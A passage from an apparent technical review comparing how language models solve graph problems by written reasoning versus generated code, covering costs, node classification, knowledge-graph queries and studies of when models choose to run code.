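Companies that offer language models online usually charge by the token, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. A graph in the prompt adds to the input cost. Written reasoning and programs add to the output cost, as does the hidden reasoning of models such as o3, which Guo and colleagues note is billed separately. Running a program also takes machine time, and someone has to set up a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a faulty program can't damage anything else. The user has to wait with either method.

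### How long the prompt gets

Wang and colleagues counted the tokens in GraphGym's prompts with OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer. The instructions take 135 tokens. On graphs of up to 1,000 nodes, each node adds three tokens and each unweighted edge adds six.

| Nodes | Sparse graph (one edge per node) | Dense graph (a quarter of all possible edges) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 225 | 231 |
| 100 | 1,035 | 7,863 |
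| 1,000 | 9,135 | 752,344 |
| 10,000 | 117,113 | 97.5 million |

Edge weights add about 30% to the token count. GraphGym's graphs with 100 or more nodes fall between the two columns on average. Those with 1,000 nodes average about 7,360 edges, which would take roughly 47,000 tokens, so the sparse example below needs relatively few tokens for any method that puts the graph in the prompt.

### A simple cost model

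Suppose a user has the same question about N graphs. Let g be the number of tokens in a prompt that contains the graph, r the number of tokens of written reasoning, p the number of tokens in a program, and x the cost of running the program once. The costs are then roughly:

- Direct reasoning: N × (g + r)
- New inline code for every graph: N × (g + p)
- One program, reused: p + N × x

In the first two methods, the model reads every graph, so the difference in cost between them depends only on r and p. An inline program must also contain a copy of the graph. For a sparse graph of 1,000 nodes, the copied edges alone take about 6,000 tokens, so inline code saves money only if the model would otherwise reason at great length. A program that reads the graph from a file avoids both the long prompt and the copy, even if the model writes a new program every time.

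The next table works this out for 1,000 sparse graphs of 1,000 nodes each. The prices are the ones Wang and colleagues paid for DeepSeek-V3.2, $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written. The prompt length is GraphGym's, rounded to 9,000 tokens. The other values are assumptions:

- Direct reasoning takes 8,000 tokens per graph, just under GraphGym's usual output limit.
- A program takes 1,000 tokens, not counting any copy of the graph. DeepSeek-V3.2's replies averaged about 1,200 tokens when it wrote GraphGym's programs and task descriptions.
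- A prompt with a file path takes 200 tokens.
- Each run takes one second on a machine that costs five cents an hour.

The accuracy figures are DeepSeek-V3.2's GraphGym scores at this size.

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total cost | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning | 9 million | 8 million | $3.50 | 29.6% | $11.82 |
| New inline code | 9 million | 7 million | $3.23 | 21.0% | $15.40 |
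| New code, graph in a file | 200,000 | 1 million | $0.32 | 79.1% | $0.41 |
| Reused code, graph in a file | 200 | 1,000 | $0.014 | 79.1% | $0.02 |

Inline code costs slightly less than direct reasoning per answer but more per correct answer. Which of the two is cheaper depends heavily on the assumed length of the reasoning. If the model reasoned for only 1,000 tokens per graph, direct reasoning would cost $1.54, less than half as much as inline code. File loading costs about a tenth as much as either, and it would still be the cheapest under any plausible change to the assumptions.

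The 79.1% in the last row is an average over many different tasks, each with its own program, so it doesn't mean that one program reused on 1,000 graphs will get about 791 right. A single program will probably either be right on nearly all of the graphs or contain a mistake that could make most of the answers wrong. It is therefore worth spending far more on testing a program that will run 1,000 times than on one that will run once.

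### When does a reused program pay for itself?

If only token prices are counted, the reused program is cheaper from the first graph, because writing it costs about 0.03 cents and one direct answer costs 0.35 cents.

Including people's time changes this. Suppose a developer earning $60 an hour spends half an hour setting up the sandbox and testing the program. That $30 would pay for about 8,600 direct answers, so direct reasoning would be cheaper for 1,000 graphs. If we compare cost per correct answer instead, the break-even point falls to about 3,200 graphs. With a model that costs thirty times as much per token, the break-even point on total cost falls to about 290 graphs. If the user's software already includes a sandbox, as many coding agents do, the developer only has to test the program.

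The half hour is an assumption, because none of the studies in this section measured how long it takes to set up a sandbox. Writing code has become cheap, as Wang and colleagues' figures for building GraphGym show. They report 2,049 requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, with 3.7 million input tokens and 2.2 million output tokens, which cost $1.14 in total. That is about half a cent for each of the 202 finished tasks, including its graph generator, loading scripts and grading programs.

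This figure leaves out the more expensive part of the work, the time people spent testing the reference programs. It may also omit some of the model's cost. Wang and colleagues describe a model writing and revising those programs, but the published breakdown lists no model requests for that stage.

### Measured time and money

Hu and colleagues compared Simple-RTC with direct answers from GPT-4o, recording time and cost per problem. They used the small graphs of NLGraph, then random shortest-path problems on graphs of 50, 100 and 200 nodes, with 20 problems of each size. The random graphs had about 30% of the possible edges.

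| Problems | GPT-4o, direct | Simple-RTC, new code | Simple-RTC, reused code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLGraph | 9.9 s, $0.0107 | 23.9 s, $0.0257 | 0.27 s, $0.0020 |
| 50 nodes | 142 s, $0.169 | 22 s, $0.038 | – |
| 100 nodes | 157 s, $0.175 | 27 s, $0.054 | – |
| 200 nodes | 208 s, $0.187 | 35 s, $0.088 | – |

On NLGraph, writing new code took 2.4 times as long and cost 2.4 times as much as answering directly. Simple-RTC sends five separate prompts for each new problem, and on a small graph those prompts take more time and money than it saves by avoiding direct reasoning.

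The extra accuracy may not make up for the extra cost. Simple-RTC scored 99.3% on NLGraph, so new code is cheaper per correct answer only if direct answers are less than about 41% accurate. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 41.4% without code. Hu and colleagues don't give this score for GPT-4o, but it was probably higher.

If the first problem costs $0.0257 and each later one of the same type costs $0.0020 because the code is reused, Simple-RTC becomes both cheaper and faster overall than GPT-4o at the third problem. It isn't clear what the $0.0020 pays for, since rerunning saved code shouldn't need a model, and 0.27 seconds would be very quick for a model's reply. Even if reuse were free, the break-even point would still be the third problem.

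Code is particularly easy to reuse on NLGraph because its questions follow fixed templates. The program that extracts the graph from one question also works on the next. Users who word their questions differently each time would need a new extraction program or have to supply the graph in a standard file.

On the larger graphs, new code was about six times as fast as direct reasoning at every size. Simple-RTC's cost advantage shrank as the graphs grew, although Hu and colleagues conclude that it "scales much better with graph size". In their figures, direct reasoning cost 4.4 times as much as Simple-RTC at 50 nodes, 3.2 times at 100 and 2.1 times at 200. From 50 to 200 nodes, the cost per problem rose by 1.8 cents for direct reasoning with GPT-4o and by 5 cents for Simple-RTC.

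This is probably because three of Simple-RTC's five prompts contain the whole question, including the graph. The design step hardly depends on graph size, as Hu and colleagues say, but the formatting and extraction steps do. A user with the graph already in a file could avoid most of that expense.

GPT-4o's own cost rose by only 11% between 50-node and 200-node graphs, even though the larger graphs in this test have about 6,000 edges, 16 times as many. A model that wrote out a check for every edge would have produced far more text on the larger graphs. GPT-4o probably took shortcuts or stopped early, in which case its cost per correct answer was higher than the figures in the table. Hu and colleagues don't report accuracy for these problems, so readers can't calculate how much higher.

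The model used in the cost tests is also uncertain. In the paper's accuracy tests, Simple-RTC runs on GPT-4o-mini, which is cheaper than GPT-4o. If it also did so in the cost tests, part of its saving on the larger graphs comes from the cheaper model, and its higher cost on NLGraph is more striking.

### Token counts when the graph stays outside the prompt

GRRAF keeps the graph out of its prompts. Li and colleagues compared its average token use per question with that of two systems that don't write code, GraphWiz and GAR. GraphWiz is the fine-tuned model that answers in words. GAR assigns a language-model agent to every node, and the agents send messages to their neighbours according to an algorithm that people wrote in advance.

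| System | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| GRRAF with NetworkX | 767 | 124 |
| GRRAF with Neo4j | 796 | 201 |
| GraphWiz (three versions) | 1,046 | 126–301 |
| GAR | 8,095 | 5,987 |

These questions involve graphs of at most 100 nodes, and at that size writing code saves few tokens compared with GraphWiz. GAR uses by far the most tokens, about 16 times as many as GRRAF with NetworkX. A system with many agents can therefore use far more tokens than a single direct answer or a program.

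Writing code saves tokens on larger graphs. On shortest-path problems, GRRAF's token count stayed constant up to 10,000 nodes, while GraphWiz's rose in proportion to graph size. GAR's rose much faster, because a larger graph means more agents, more neighbours to write to and more rounds of messages. A single GraphGym prompt for a sparse graph of 10,000 nodes is about 130 times as long as GRRAF's combined input and output for an average question. GRRAF's constant count assumes the graph is already in storage. If the user supplies it as text, the model first has to write code to load it.

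GRRAF writes new code for every question, even when hundreds of questions differ only in their graphs and node numbers. Ordinary software could fill in the placeholders in GRRAF's template without calling the model again. Each of Li and colleagues' tasks has 400 questions, so this would cut the tokens used per task from more than 350,000 to about 900. They didn't test this, so the saving is an estimate.

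### Waiting for programs that don't finish

Token counts leave out the time programs spend running, which can be the largest use of resources on hard problems. With NetworkX, 5.4% of GRRAF's questions reached its five-minute limit at least once. Averaged over all questions, those timeouts add at least 16 seconds of machine time per question. A question whose programs never finish can take 15 minutes or more before GRRAF falls back on a direct answer, so it uses the resources of both approaches.

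A shorter time limit would save time but lose some correct answers. Li and colleagues found that average accuracy rose as they extended the limit to five minutes, with no gain beyond that. Allowing more than three rounds of repair slightly lowered accuracy, so the extra tokens would have been wasted.

On easier problems, the program's running time hardly matters. Guo and colleagues report that a standard search program solves their swapping puzzles in less than a tenth of a second. The models they used through online services had a median runtime of 13.5 seconds, ranging from 3.1 to 21.4 seconds. Using a solver doesn't remove all of that delay, because a model still has to read the puzzle and call the solver.

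Guo and colleagues suggest that this overhead may not be worthwhile on puzzles of up to ten swaps, which models usually solve without help, but they don't compare the cost of the two methods at each depth. On those puzzles, the solver raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 94.2%. Direct reasoning would therefore cost less per correct answer if delegation increased the cost of an answer by more than about 8%.

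## Does the advantage hold when nodes carry text or facts?

Replacing every node name with a number doesn't change the shortest path in a graph, but other graph questions depend on what the text means. In a citation network, where each node is a paper, the task may be to identify a paper's field. In a knowledge graph, where each edge represents a fact, the task is to match a question in ordinary words to the right facts. Connections help with both tasks, but no exact algorithm determines a paper's field the way Dijkstra's algorithm computes a distance.

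### Two tasks that depend on meaning

Node classification means predicting the category of a node from its text, its connections and the known categories of other nodes. *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Cora, a network of 2,708 machine-learning papers in seven categories. One paper, "A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Job-Shop Scheduling", has six neighbours. Five of them have known categories, four in reinforcement learning and one in neural networks. The title and the neighbours both suggest that the paper's category is reinforcement learning.

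Knowledge-graph question answering means finding the answer to an ordinary question in a graph of facts. Each fact has three parts, such as (Albert Einstein, place of birth, Ulm). To answer "Where was Einstein born?", a system has to match "Einstein" to the right node and "born" to the relation "place of birth". A program can then look up the answer.

### Node classification with prompts, tools and code

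Finkelshtein and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gave models access to a graph in three ways:

- Prompting: one prompt contains the node's text, usually with the texts and known categories of its neighbours (1-hop) or of their neighbours too (2-hop).
- Tools: the model chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as fetching a node's neighbours, and sees each result before choosing again.
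- Code, which they call Graph-as-Code: the graph is in a table, and the model writes one line of Python at a time to query it, reading each result before it continues.

For the job-shop paper, one line of code fetched the title and another fetched the neighbours' categories. The model then used this evidence to name the paper's category. This differs from code delegation as defined in the first section, where the program produces the answer.

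The main tests used OpenAI's o4-mini. The table gives accuracy for the node's text alone, the best prompt that included neighbours, the larger of the two tool sets, and code.

| Dataset | Text alone | Best prompt | Tools | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 64.2% | 83.4% | 81.4% | 85.2% |
| PubMed (papers) | 89.2% | 91.8% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| arXiv (papers) | 68.1% | 74.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
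| CiteSeer (papers) | 68.2% | 70.2% | 68.7% | 71.8% |
| Products (shop items) | 70.0% | 82.2% | 78.5% | 82.7% |
| Computers (shop items) | 65.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 86.2% |
| Photo (shop items) | 69.8% | 85.8% | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| Cornell (web pages) | 81.6% | 84.2% | 91.1% | 92.7% |
| Texas (web pages) | 53.2% | 71.4% | 63.7% | 73.6% |
| Washington (web pages) | 80.1% | 84.4% | 80.4% | 82.0% |
| Wisconsin (web pages) | 84.8% | 91.5% | 87.4% | 89.2% |
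| Wiki-CS (web pages) | 74.0% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| Reddit (users) | 47.9% | 59.3% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| Instagram (users) | 48.0% | 56.1% | 48.2% | 56.4% |

Finkelshtein and colleagues conclude that code performs best overall. It beat the best prompt on 11 of the 14 datasets, but its average lead was only 0.9 points, or 0.3 without Cornell. Prompting won by about two points each on PubMed, Washington and Wisconsin. On every dataset except Cornell, the difference is within the spread between repeated runs. Code led by 8.5 points on Cornell, but that amounts to about three pages, because the dataset has only 191 pages and a fifth of them are for testing. Tool use did nearly as well there, so most of the gain probably came from looking things up step by step, which doesn't require code.

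Methods without a language model beat all three approaches on two datasets. Always choosing the most common category scored 65.1% on Instagram. Label propagation, a short program that spreads known categories along the edges without reading any text, scored 78.9% on Texas.

The study also tested shortest paths on random 50-node graphs, and the results show how different these tasks are from classical ones. Code gave the exact distance every time. The 2-hop prompt gave it only for distances of one and two, because it left out the rest of the graph.

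### Long texts and crowded neighbourhoods

Prompts grow quickly when nodes have long texts or many neighbours. On Wiki-CS, where pages average about 18 links, a 2-hop prompt averages 1.16 million tokens, above o4-mini's limit of 200,000. Code uses about 57,000 tokens. The 2-hop prompts also hit the limit on Products, Texas, Reddit, Computers, Photo and Instagram.

Finkelshtein and colleagues say that code "significantly outperforms" prompting on datasets with long texts. That is true when the prompt must include the full two-hop neighbourhood, because most such prompts don't fit in the context window. But a prompt with only the immediate neighbours, or with a sample of the wider neighbourhood, came within 2.3 points of code on all six long-text datasets. On Wiki-CS, replacing distant neighbours with summaries reduced the gap to half a point.

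Code didn't save tokens compared with those shorter prompts, except on Wiki-CS. On Reddit, a 1-hop prompt averaged 10,300 tokens, while code used 14,900. On Photo, the 1-hop prompt averaged 36,100 and code used 41,500.

Stronger models did better with both methods. On the four datasets where 2-hop prompts fitted, code scored an average of 3.5 points higher than prompting with a Llama model and 2.5 points higher with GPT-5, and most of the GPT-5 difference came from the Cornell dataset. Turning on reasoning made more difference than using code, adding 6 to 9 points on every dataset for Phi-4 and Qwen models, with or without code.

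Training on labelled nodes can help more than either writing code or reasoning directly. LLaGA, a trained system that feeds graph structure into a language model, beat o4-mini with code on all five datasets that the study compares. The margin was 0.7 points on Photo and 11.8 on Instagram. LLaGA's scores come from an earlier study, so the test conditions may have differed.

### Removing edges, text and categories

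Finkelshtein and colleagues deleted edges, shortened texts and hid known categories to find out what each method relies on. On Cora and arXiv, deleting edges hurt both methods most, because papers in those datasets mostly cite others in the same category. On Cornell, where only about 12% of links join pages of the same type, shortening the texts hurt more than deleting edges.

On Photo, shortening the texts could even improve the 2-hop prompt, because more of the neighbourhood then fitted.

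With all edges removed but the texts intact, code stayed accurate, while the accuracy of prompting fell sharply. Without edges, a 2-hop prompt contains only the node itself, whereas code can search the whole table for similar papers with known categories. This advantage comes from access to more nodes, so a search engine that added similar papers to the prompt might provide much of the same benefit.

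Code also stayed accurate when edges were removed and categories were hidden, as long as the texts remained. Finkelshtein and colleagues conclude that code shifts to relying on whichever kind of information is most useful.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on that. They connected the nodes at random, which made the edges useless. A model that relied on the most useful information would have ignored them and matched its score for the text alone. But code scored 56.5% on Cora and 72.9% on Cornell, compared with 64.2% and 81.6% for the title alone. It also did slightly worse than the 1-hop prompt on all six datasets where that prompt fitted. So although the model could adapt to missing edges, it didn't ignore misleading ones.

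### Running code over a knowledge graph

Code has a clearer advantage on knowledge graphs, where a question may involve thousands of facts. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-on-Graph*, describe a system that keeps those facts out of the prompt. For a question about who was governor of Ohio before 10 January 2011, it works in three stages:

1. Planning: the model chooses the next subtask, such as finding Ohio's governors. A later subtask filters them by date.
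2. Coding: software retrieves the relevant part of the graph and describes its types and relations as Python classes. The model sees these descriptions, without the facts themselves, and writes a program that uses them.
3. Executing: software loads the facts into the classes and runs the program. If it crashes or returns nothing, the model gets up to a set number of retries.

The model then decides whether it needs another subtask. Ding and colleagues tested the system on three sets of questions about Freebase, a large knowledge graph, and measured the effects of removing parts of the system. All the scores below are for DeepSeek-V3.2.

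| Version | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, without the graph | 75.3% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| Facts in the prompt, no code | 84.9% | 70.5% | 81.6% |
| Code without retries | 85.9% | 67.5% | 85.9% |
| Full system | 88.7% | 79.1% | 91.0% |

Code with retries scored 4 to 9 points higher than putting facts in the prompt. Part of the gain comes from access to more facts, since the version without code received at most 500 per subtask, while the full system's programs worked over about 20,000 per question on CWQ. On CWQ, which has the most complex questions of the datasets, code without retries did worse than no code.

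A weaker model gained less from Code-on-Graph. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, Code-on-Graph scored 7 points lower on WebQSP and 3 points lower on CWQ than Plan-on-Graph, an earlier system that puts selected facts in the prompt, but 5 points higher on GrailQA. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it scored higher than Plan-on-Graph on all three benchmarks but used more tokens on each.

These tests also give the system the nodes that the question mentions, so they don't measure whether it can work out which "Ohio" or "Lincoln" the user means.

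### How a question becomes a query

Many organisations keep their graphs in databases, and a model can write a query for the database to run. Two common query languages are Cypher, which GRRAF used for textbook problems, and SPARQL, which works with Wikidata, the knowledge graph linked to Wikipedia.

Chen and Ozsoy (2026), in *CypherGuard*, use the question of how many countries Germany has diplomatic relations with. Turning it into Cypher takes four decisions:

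| Decision | Choice | Part of the query |
|---|---|---|
| Which node? | The country named Germany | `(:Country {name:'Germany'})` |
| Which relation? | The one for diplomatic relations | `hasDiplomaticRelationWith` |
| Which direction? | From Germany to the other country | `->` |
| What to return? | A number, because the question asks "how many" | `count(c)` |

The complete query is:

```cypher
MATCH (:Country {name:'Germany'})-[:hasDiplomaticRelationWith]->(c:Country)
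RETURN count(c)
```

This database stores nearly every diplomatic relation as two edges, one in each direction. Because diplomatic relations are mutual, a model may reasonably leave out the arrowhead and match edges in both directions. The query then counts most partners twice, without an error message.

About 5% of the edges have no matching edge in the other direction, so the query with the arrow would miss a partner whose only edge leads towards Germany. Matching both directions and counting each country once would avoid both problems.

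Wikidata adds another difficulty because its queries identify nodes and relations by codes, such as P57 for the relation "director". A model that relies on memory can easily use the wrong code. *GRASP* (2025) reports that models without help never wrote a fully correct query to find who was governor of Ohio at the end of 2011. Newer systems therefore let the model search for codes, inspect the relations around a node, run a trial query and revise it.

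### Valid queries with wrong or empty answers

A query can follow every rule of its language and still fail in several ways. In the next table, the question about Marta, a Brazilian footballer, comes from Ding and colleagues' error analysis of their Python programs. Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy found the *Decoupled* and Olympic examples by comparing Wikipedia tables with Wikidata (*Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, 2026). The other two examples come from Chen and Ozsoy.

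| Problem | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relation stored in both directions | How many countries does Germany have relations with? | About twice the right number |
| Name differs from the stored one | Which films are from the United States? | Nothing, because the stored name is "United States of America" |
| Similar but wrong relation | Where does Marta play soccer? | A club from Marta's player statistics, instead of the teams whose rosters list Marta |
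| Missing fact | Who directed the TV series *Decoupled*? | Nothing, although the series and its director are both in Wikidata |
| Missing detail | Who was fastest in the first 100-metre semi-final at the 2012 Olympics? | Usain Bolt instead of Justin Gatlin, because Wikidata doesn't distinguish one semi-final from another |

A better query can fix the first three problems, but it can't find the director of *Decoupled* or tell the semi-finals apart, because the graph lacks that information.

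Chen and Ozsoy measured how often valid queries give wrong answers on CypherBench, a set of 2,348 questions over seven graphs. GPT-5.4-mini's queries ran without error on 93.5% of the questions and gave the right answer on 63.4%, so about 30% ran but gave a wrong or empty result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 71.8% correctly.

Cazzaro, Lennon and Quattoni (2026), in *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on four benchmarks with reasoning turned off. The scores include partial credit for partly correct results. Both models scored about 89% on CypherBench and 88% on MindTheQuery, but only 63% to 71% on the other two benchmarks.

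Some of that shortfall comes from the benchmarks. For example, one question asks for certain pieces of equipment, but the reference query also returns each one's type, so a model that returns only what the user asked for loses marks. Knowledge of the particular database also matters. Cazzaro and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on questions generated automatically from each target graph. It averaged 74%, close to the 79% of the two far larger models, and beat both on a benchmark about crime investigations.

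### Is an empty result a mistake?

Chen and Ozsoy's system, CypherGuard, uses ordinary software to find some of these errors. It checks whether a relation is stored in both directions, corrects arrows that conflict with the database's structure, and looks up stored names that resemble the one in the query. If a query returns nothing, it reverses all the arrows and tries again before asking the model for a new query. It also gives the model worked examples and a list of rules drawn from past mistakes.

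With CypherGuard, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on CypherBench rose to 88.5% and Sonnet 4.6's to 94.7%. The gains were smaller on a dataset from Neo4j, the database company where Ozsoy works, at 9 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 6 for Sonnet. Nearly all the remaining CypherBench errors came from queries that ran and returned something, so they didn't trigger a repair.

Code-on-Graph also treats an empty result as a failure, and *AutoSchema* (2026) treats it as a sign that the query may use the wrong node, relation or source. This usually helps, but an empty result is sometimes correct. Suppose a graph links people to their fathers, and a user asks for the children of someone who has none. Reversing the arrow in the query would return that person's father, and CypherGuard would accept the result because it isn't empty.

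Current benchmarks are poor at detecting this kind of error. Cazzaro and colleagues removed every question whose reference query returns nothing, and Chen and Ozsoy did the same with the Neo4j dataset. *MetaboT* (2025), a system for chemistry data, tries to distinguish a faulty query from missing data by rewriting the query. If the new query finds something, the system treats the old one as wrong, but if it finds nothing, the data may be missing or both queries may be wrong.

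### Which parts can code take over?

Zhang and Tsuda (2026), in *SAGA*, sorted 111 wrong answers that SPINACH gave to Wikidata questions. SPINACH is an earlier system that writes SPARQL step by step. In 37% of the wrong answers, the query used a relation that doesn't fit the type of node, such as one meant for species applied to a person. In 33%, it used the wrong node. The other 30% used the right nodes and relations, but the query was badly built. About 70% of the failures therefore came from errors in matching the question's words to the graph.

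Code can check part of that matching. Zhang and Tsuda's system hides relations whose declared type conflicts with the node. For the novel *The Call of the Wild*, this removed 12 of 24 candidate relations. But such checks depend on the quality of the declarations. Across four datasets, the filter also hid 38% of the relations that the reference queries needed. In a separate test, removing all the declarations lowered the average score only from 48.6% to 46.1%, while removing a quarter of them lowered it to 43.8%.

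Once the model has chosen the right nodes and relations, code can follow edges and filter, count, sort and combine results over far more facts than a prompt can hold. In node classification, code can fetch neighbours and count their categories, but the model still has to judge what a title is about and whether the neighbours are relevant. *Chain of Code* split the work between Python and the model similarly.

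For the question about Ohio's governors, a program can accurately compare the dates of every governor's term, but the model still has to decide whether "before 10 January 2011" means every governor who took office before that date or only the one whose term was ending.

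## Do models know when to write code?

In the comparisons in earlier sections, researchers told each model whether to reason in words or write a program. People who type a graph problem into a chatbot rarely specify the method, so a model with an interpreter has to decide whether to use it.

A model can also run code without handing over the hard part of the problem. Suppose it looks for the shortest path from node 8 to node 5 on the 12-edge graph, settles on the route through nodes 0 and 4, and then writes this:

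```python
# Shortest path: 8 -> 0 -> 4 -> 5
print(1 + 2 + 3)
```

Python adds correctly and prints 6, but the right answer is 4, by a path through node 6. The model searched in words and used the interpreter only for the addition.

### The first systematic study

*Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 14 tasks that a program can solve. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The tasks included multiplying large numbers, counting letters in a word, working out dates and planning robots' moves. None of them is a textbook graph problem, but some, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, require a search.

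The researchers compared ten ways of steering a model. Some prompts required only text or only code, and others let the model choose. Three of the models could also use Code Interpreter, OpenAI's built-in tool for running Python.

When GPT-4o had Code Interpreter for multiplication, it worked in words for small numbers and in code for very large ones, and both worked. It made its mistakes on numbers in between, where it often still answered in words. It ran code on 77% of the questions and got all of them right. It answered the other 23% in words and got more than two-thirds of those wrong. If graph problems follow the same pattern, models are most likely to fail on graphs slightly too large for them to reason through reliably.

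GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 ran code on every multiplication question and scored 100%, so the weaker models beat the stronger one. The same thing happened on Game 24, which asks for an equation that makes 24 from a given set of numbers. A short program can solve it by trying every combination.

| Instructions for Game 24 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use text" | 23% | 16% | 4% |
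| "Use code", without Code Interpreter | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Instructions from AutoGen, a toolkit for building agents | 88% | 13% | 91% |
| Code Interpreter, free choice | 18% | 62% | 92% |
| Code Interpreter and "use code" | 63% | 83% | 6% |

GPT-4o never ran code on this game when it had a free choice. Chen and colleagues think larger models are overconfident about reasoning in words.

Telling models to use code did not reliably improve their results. With Code Interpreter, the instruction raised GPT-4o's score from 18% to 63% but lowered GPT-3.5's from 92% to 6%. GPT-3.5 wrote code for every question with or without the instruction, so the instruction must have changed the kind of program it wrote. The researchers found that models told to use code often wrote "text-like" programs, which checked a few guesses instead of searching.

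Code wasn't always the better method either. With GPT-4o, the prompt demanding text beat the one demanding code on nine of the 14 tasks. One program for a date question left out the 176 days that had passed. Another, for assigning robots to lift boxes, ran into an infinite loop.

Even so, GPT-4o's average success rate was about the same with both prompts, 65% for text and 67% for code, because code did much better on multiplication and letter counting. With Code Interpreter and the choice of text or code, it averaged 69%. Picking the better of the two prompts for each task would have given 74%, so GPT-4o got less than a third of the possible gain over always writing code. That gain may not have come from good choices, because Code Interpreter also lets a model revise its programs.

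No method was best on every task. Asking the model for one answer in text and one in code, then having it combine them, gave the highest average across the six models. GPT-4o scored 74% this way, but the method used about three and a half times as many tokens as Code Interpreter, and GPT-3.5 did better when it always wrote code.

In another method, the model rated its confidence in solving the problem with text and with code, each from 0 to 10, and used whichever scored higher. GPT-4o wrote code for about two-thirds of the Game 24 questions with this prompt, and its score rose from 18% to 66%. It could apparently recognize that code suited the game, but didn't act on this unless prompted to compare the two options. With Mixtral, a weaker model, the same prompt gave the lowest average score of any method.

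### Giving the decision to a second model

Yongchao Chen, the study's lead author, and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters to guide GPT-4o over several rounds (*CodeSteer*; Chen, Hao et al., 2025). In each round, the Llama model reads GPT-4o's latest answer and either accepts it or prompts another attempt. It can prompt GPT-4o to switch between text and code, or to write a more sophisticated program.

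Two checks help the guide. A script scans each program for loops, searches and other signs of real computation, which would catch a program like the three-number sum above. GPT-4o also writes a separate program to test its answer.

In training, guidance that led to a correct final answer in round i scored 15 − i, and guidance that led to a wrong one scored −i. Earlier rounds received the average score of the rounds that could follow them. The researchers trained the guide to prefer higher-scoring guidance. Because a wrong answer in round 2 scored higher than a wrong answer in round 5, this could teach the guide to give up quickly. To prevent this, they used only pairs of guidance in which at least one had a positive score.

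They tested the system on 37 tasks, including Sudoku, Game 24 and the eight queens puzzle. The scores below are relative, with each result divided by the best result any method achieved on that task.

| Method with GPT-4o | All 37 tasks | Nine tasks not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Never code | 52.1 | 37.9 |
| Always code | 69.6 | 63.2 |
| Code Interpreter, free choice | 70.5 | 61.9 |
| Trained guide, one choice at the start | 77.9 | 72.1 |
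| CodeSteer | 86.4 | 81.3 |

GPT-4o's own choices were again hardly better than always writing code. A trained guide that chose the method once added about seven points, and the full system added almost nine more. CodeSteer scored 77.3 without the script and 75.0 without the test program, both slightly below the guide that chose only once, so checking the work mattered at least as much as picking the right method.

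The best method in the earlier study, which combines a text answer with a code answer, scored only 63.1 here. GPT-4o's text answers were much weaker on these tasks, and the model probably chose them too often.

### Training the model itself

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, trained three Qwen2.5 models to choose between text and code without a guide. They first fine-tuned the models on 6,500 solutions in which GPT-4o had used text, code or both. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a bonus or penalty of 0.1 for format, and a penalty of 0.1 for taking more than six turns. They trained the models on 107 tasks and tested them on 37 others.

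This kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the ones that beat the group's average. If all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Many of the problems were far too easy or too hard to teach the models much.

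The researchers therefore estimated the model's chance p of solving each problem from 20 attempts, gave the problem a score of 4p(1 − p), and trained on the highest-scoring problems first. A problem the model solved in 10 of its 20 attempts scored 1, while one it solved only once scored 0.19. For the largest model, this ordering raised test accuracy from 63.6% to 72.4%.

| Model | Never code | Always code | Own choice, untrained | Own choice, trained |
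|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.3% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% | 41.5% | 38.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.1% | 47.0% | 44.4% | 72.4% |

Before training, every model did worse when it chose whether to write code than when it always wrote code. On the seven test tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, the 14B model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.4% when it had the option of running code. After training, the same model slightly outperformed GPT-4o with Code Interpreter, which scored 70.9%.

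Better choices about when to write code can explain at most part of these gains, because training also taught the models to write better programs, repair them and check their answers. The researchers also trained versions on the same amount of data to use only text or only code, and these improved less. But they had only one turn, so the difference may come from the other models' extra attempts.

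### How newer models choose

Chen and colleagues also describe a case where GPT-5 was told to use code and wrote a program that gave the right solution, but still relied on the wrong answer it had reached in words. This is one example, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5 does this.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured how often models used an optional Python tool on GSM8K's school word problems. They first split the questions for each model into those it answered correctly at least half the time without Python ("easy" below) and the rest ("hard").

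| Model | Python calls per question (easy / hard) | Easy questions, without → with Python | Hard questions, without → with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 99% → 95% | 11% → 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 / 0.88 | 98% → 86% | 12% → 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 / 0.33 | 71% → 73% | 23% → 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 / 1.26 | 99% → 94% | 9% → 20% |

A model that could predict its own errors would call Python far more often on the hard questions. GPT-5.2 doubled its rate but still rarely used Python, Gemini's rate hardly changed, and Claude's fell.

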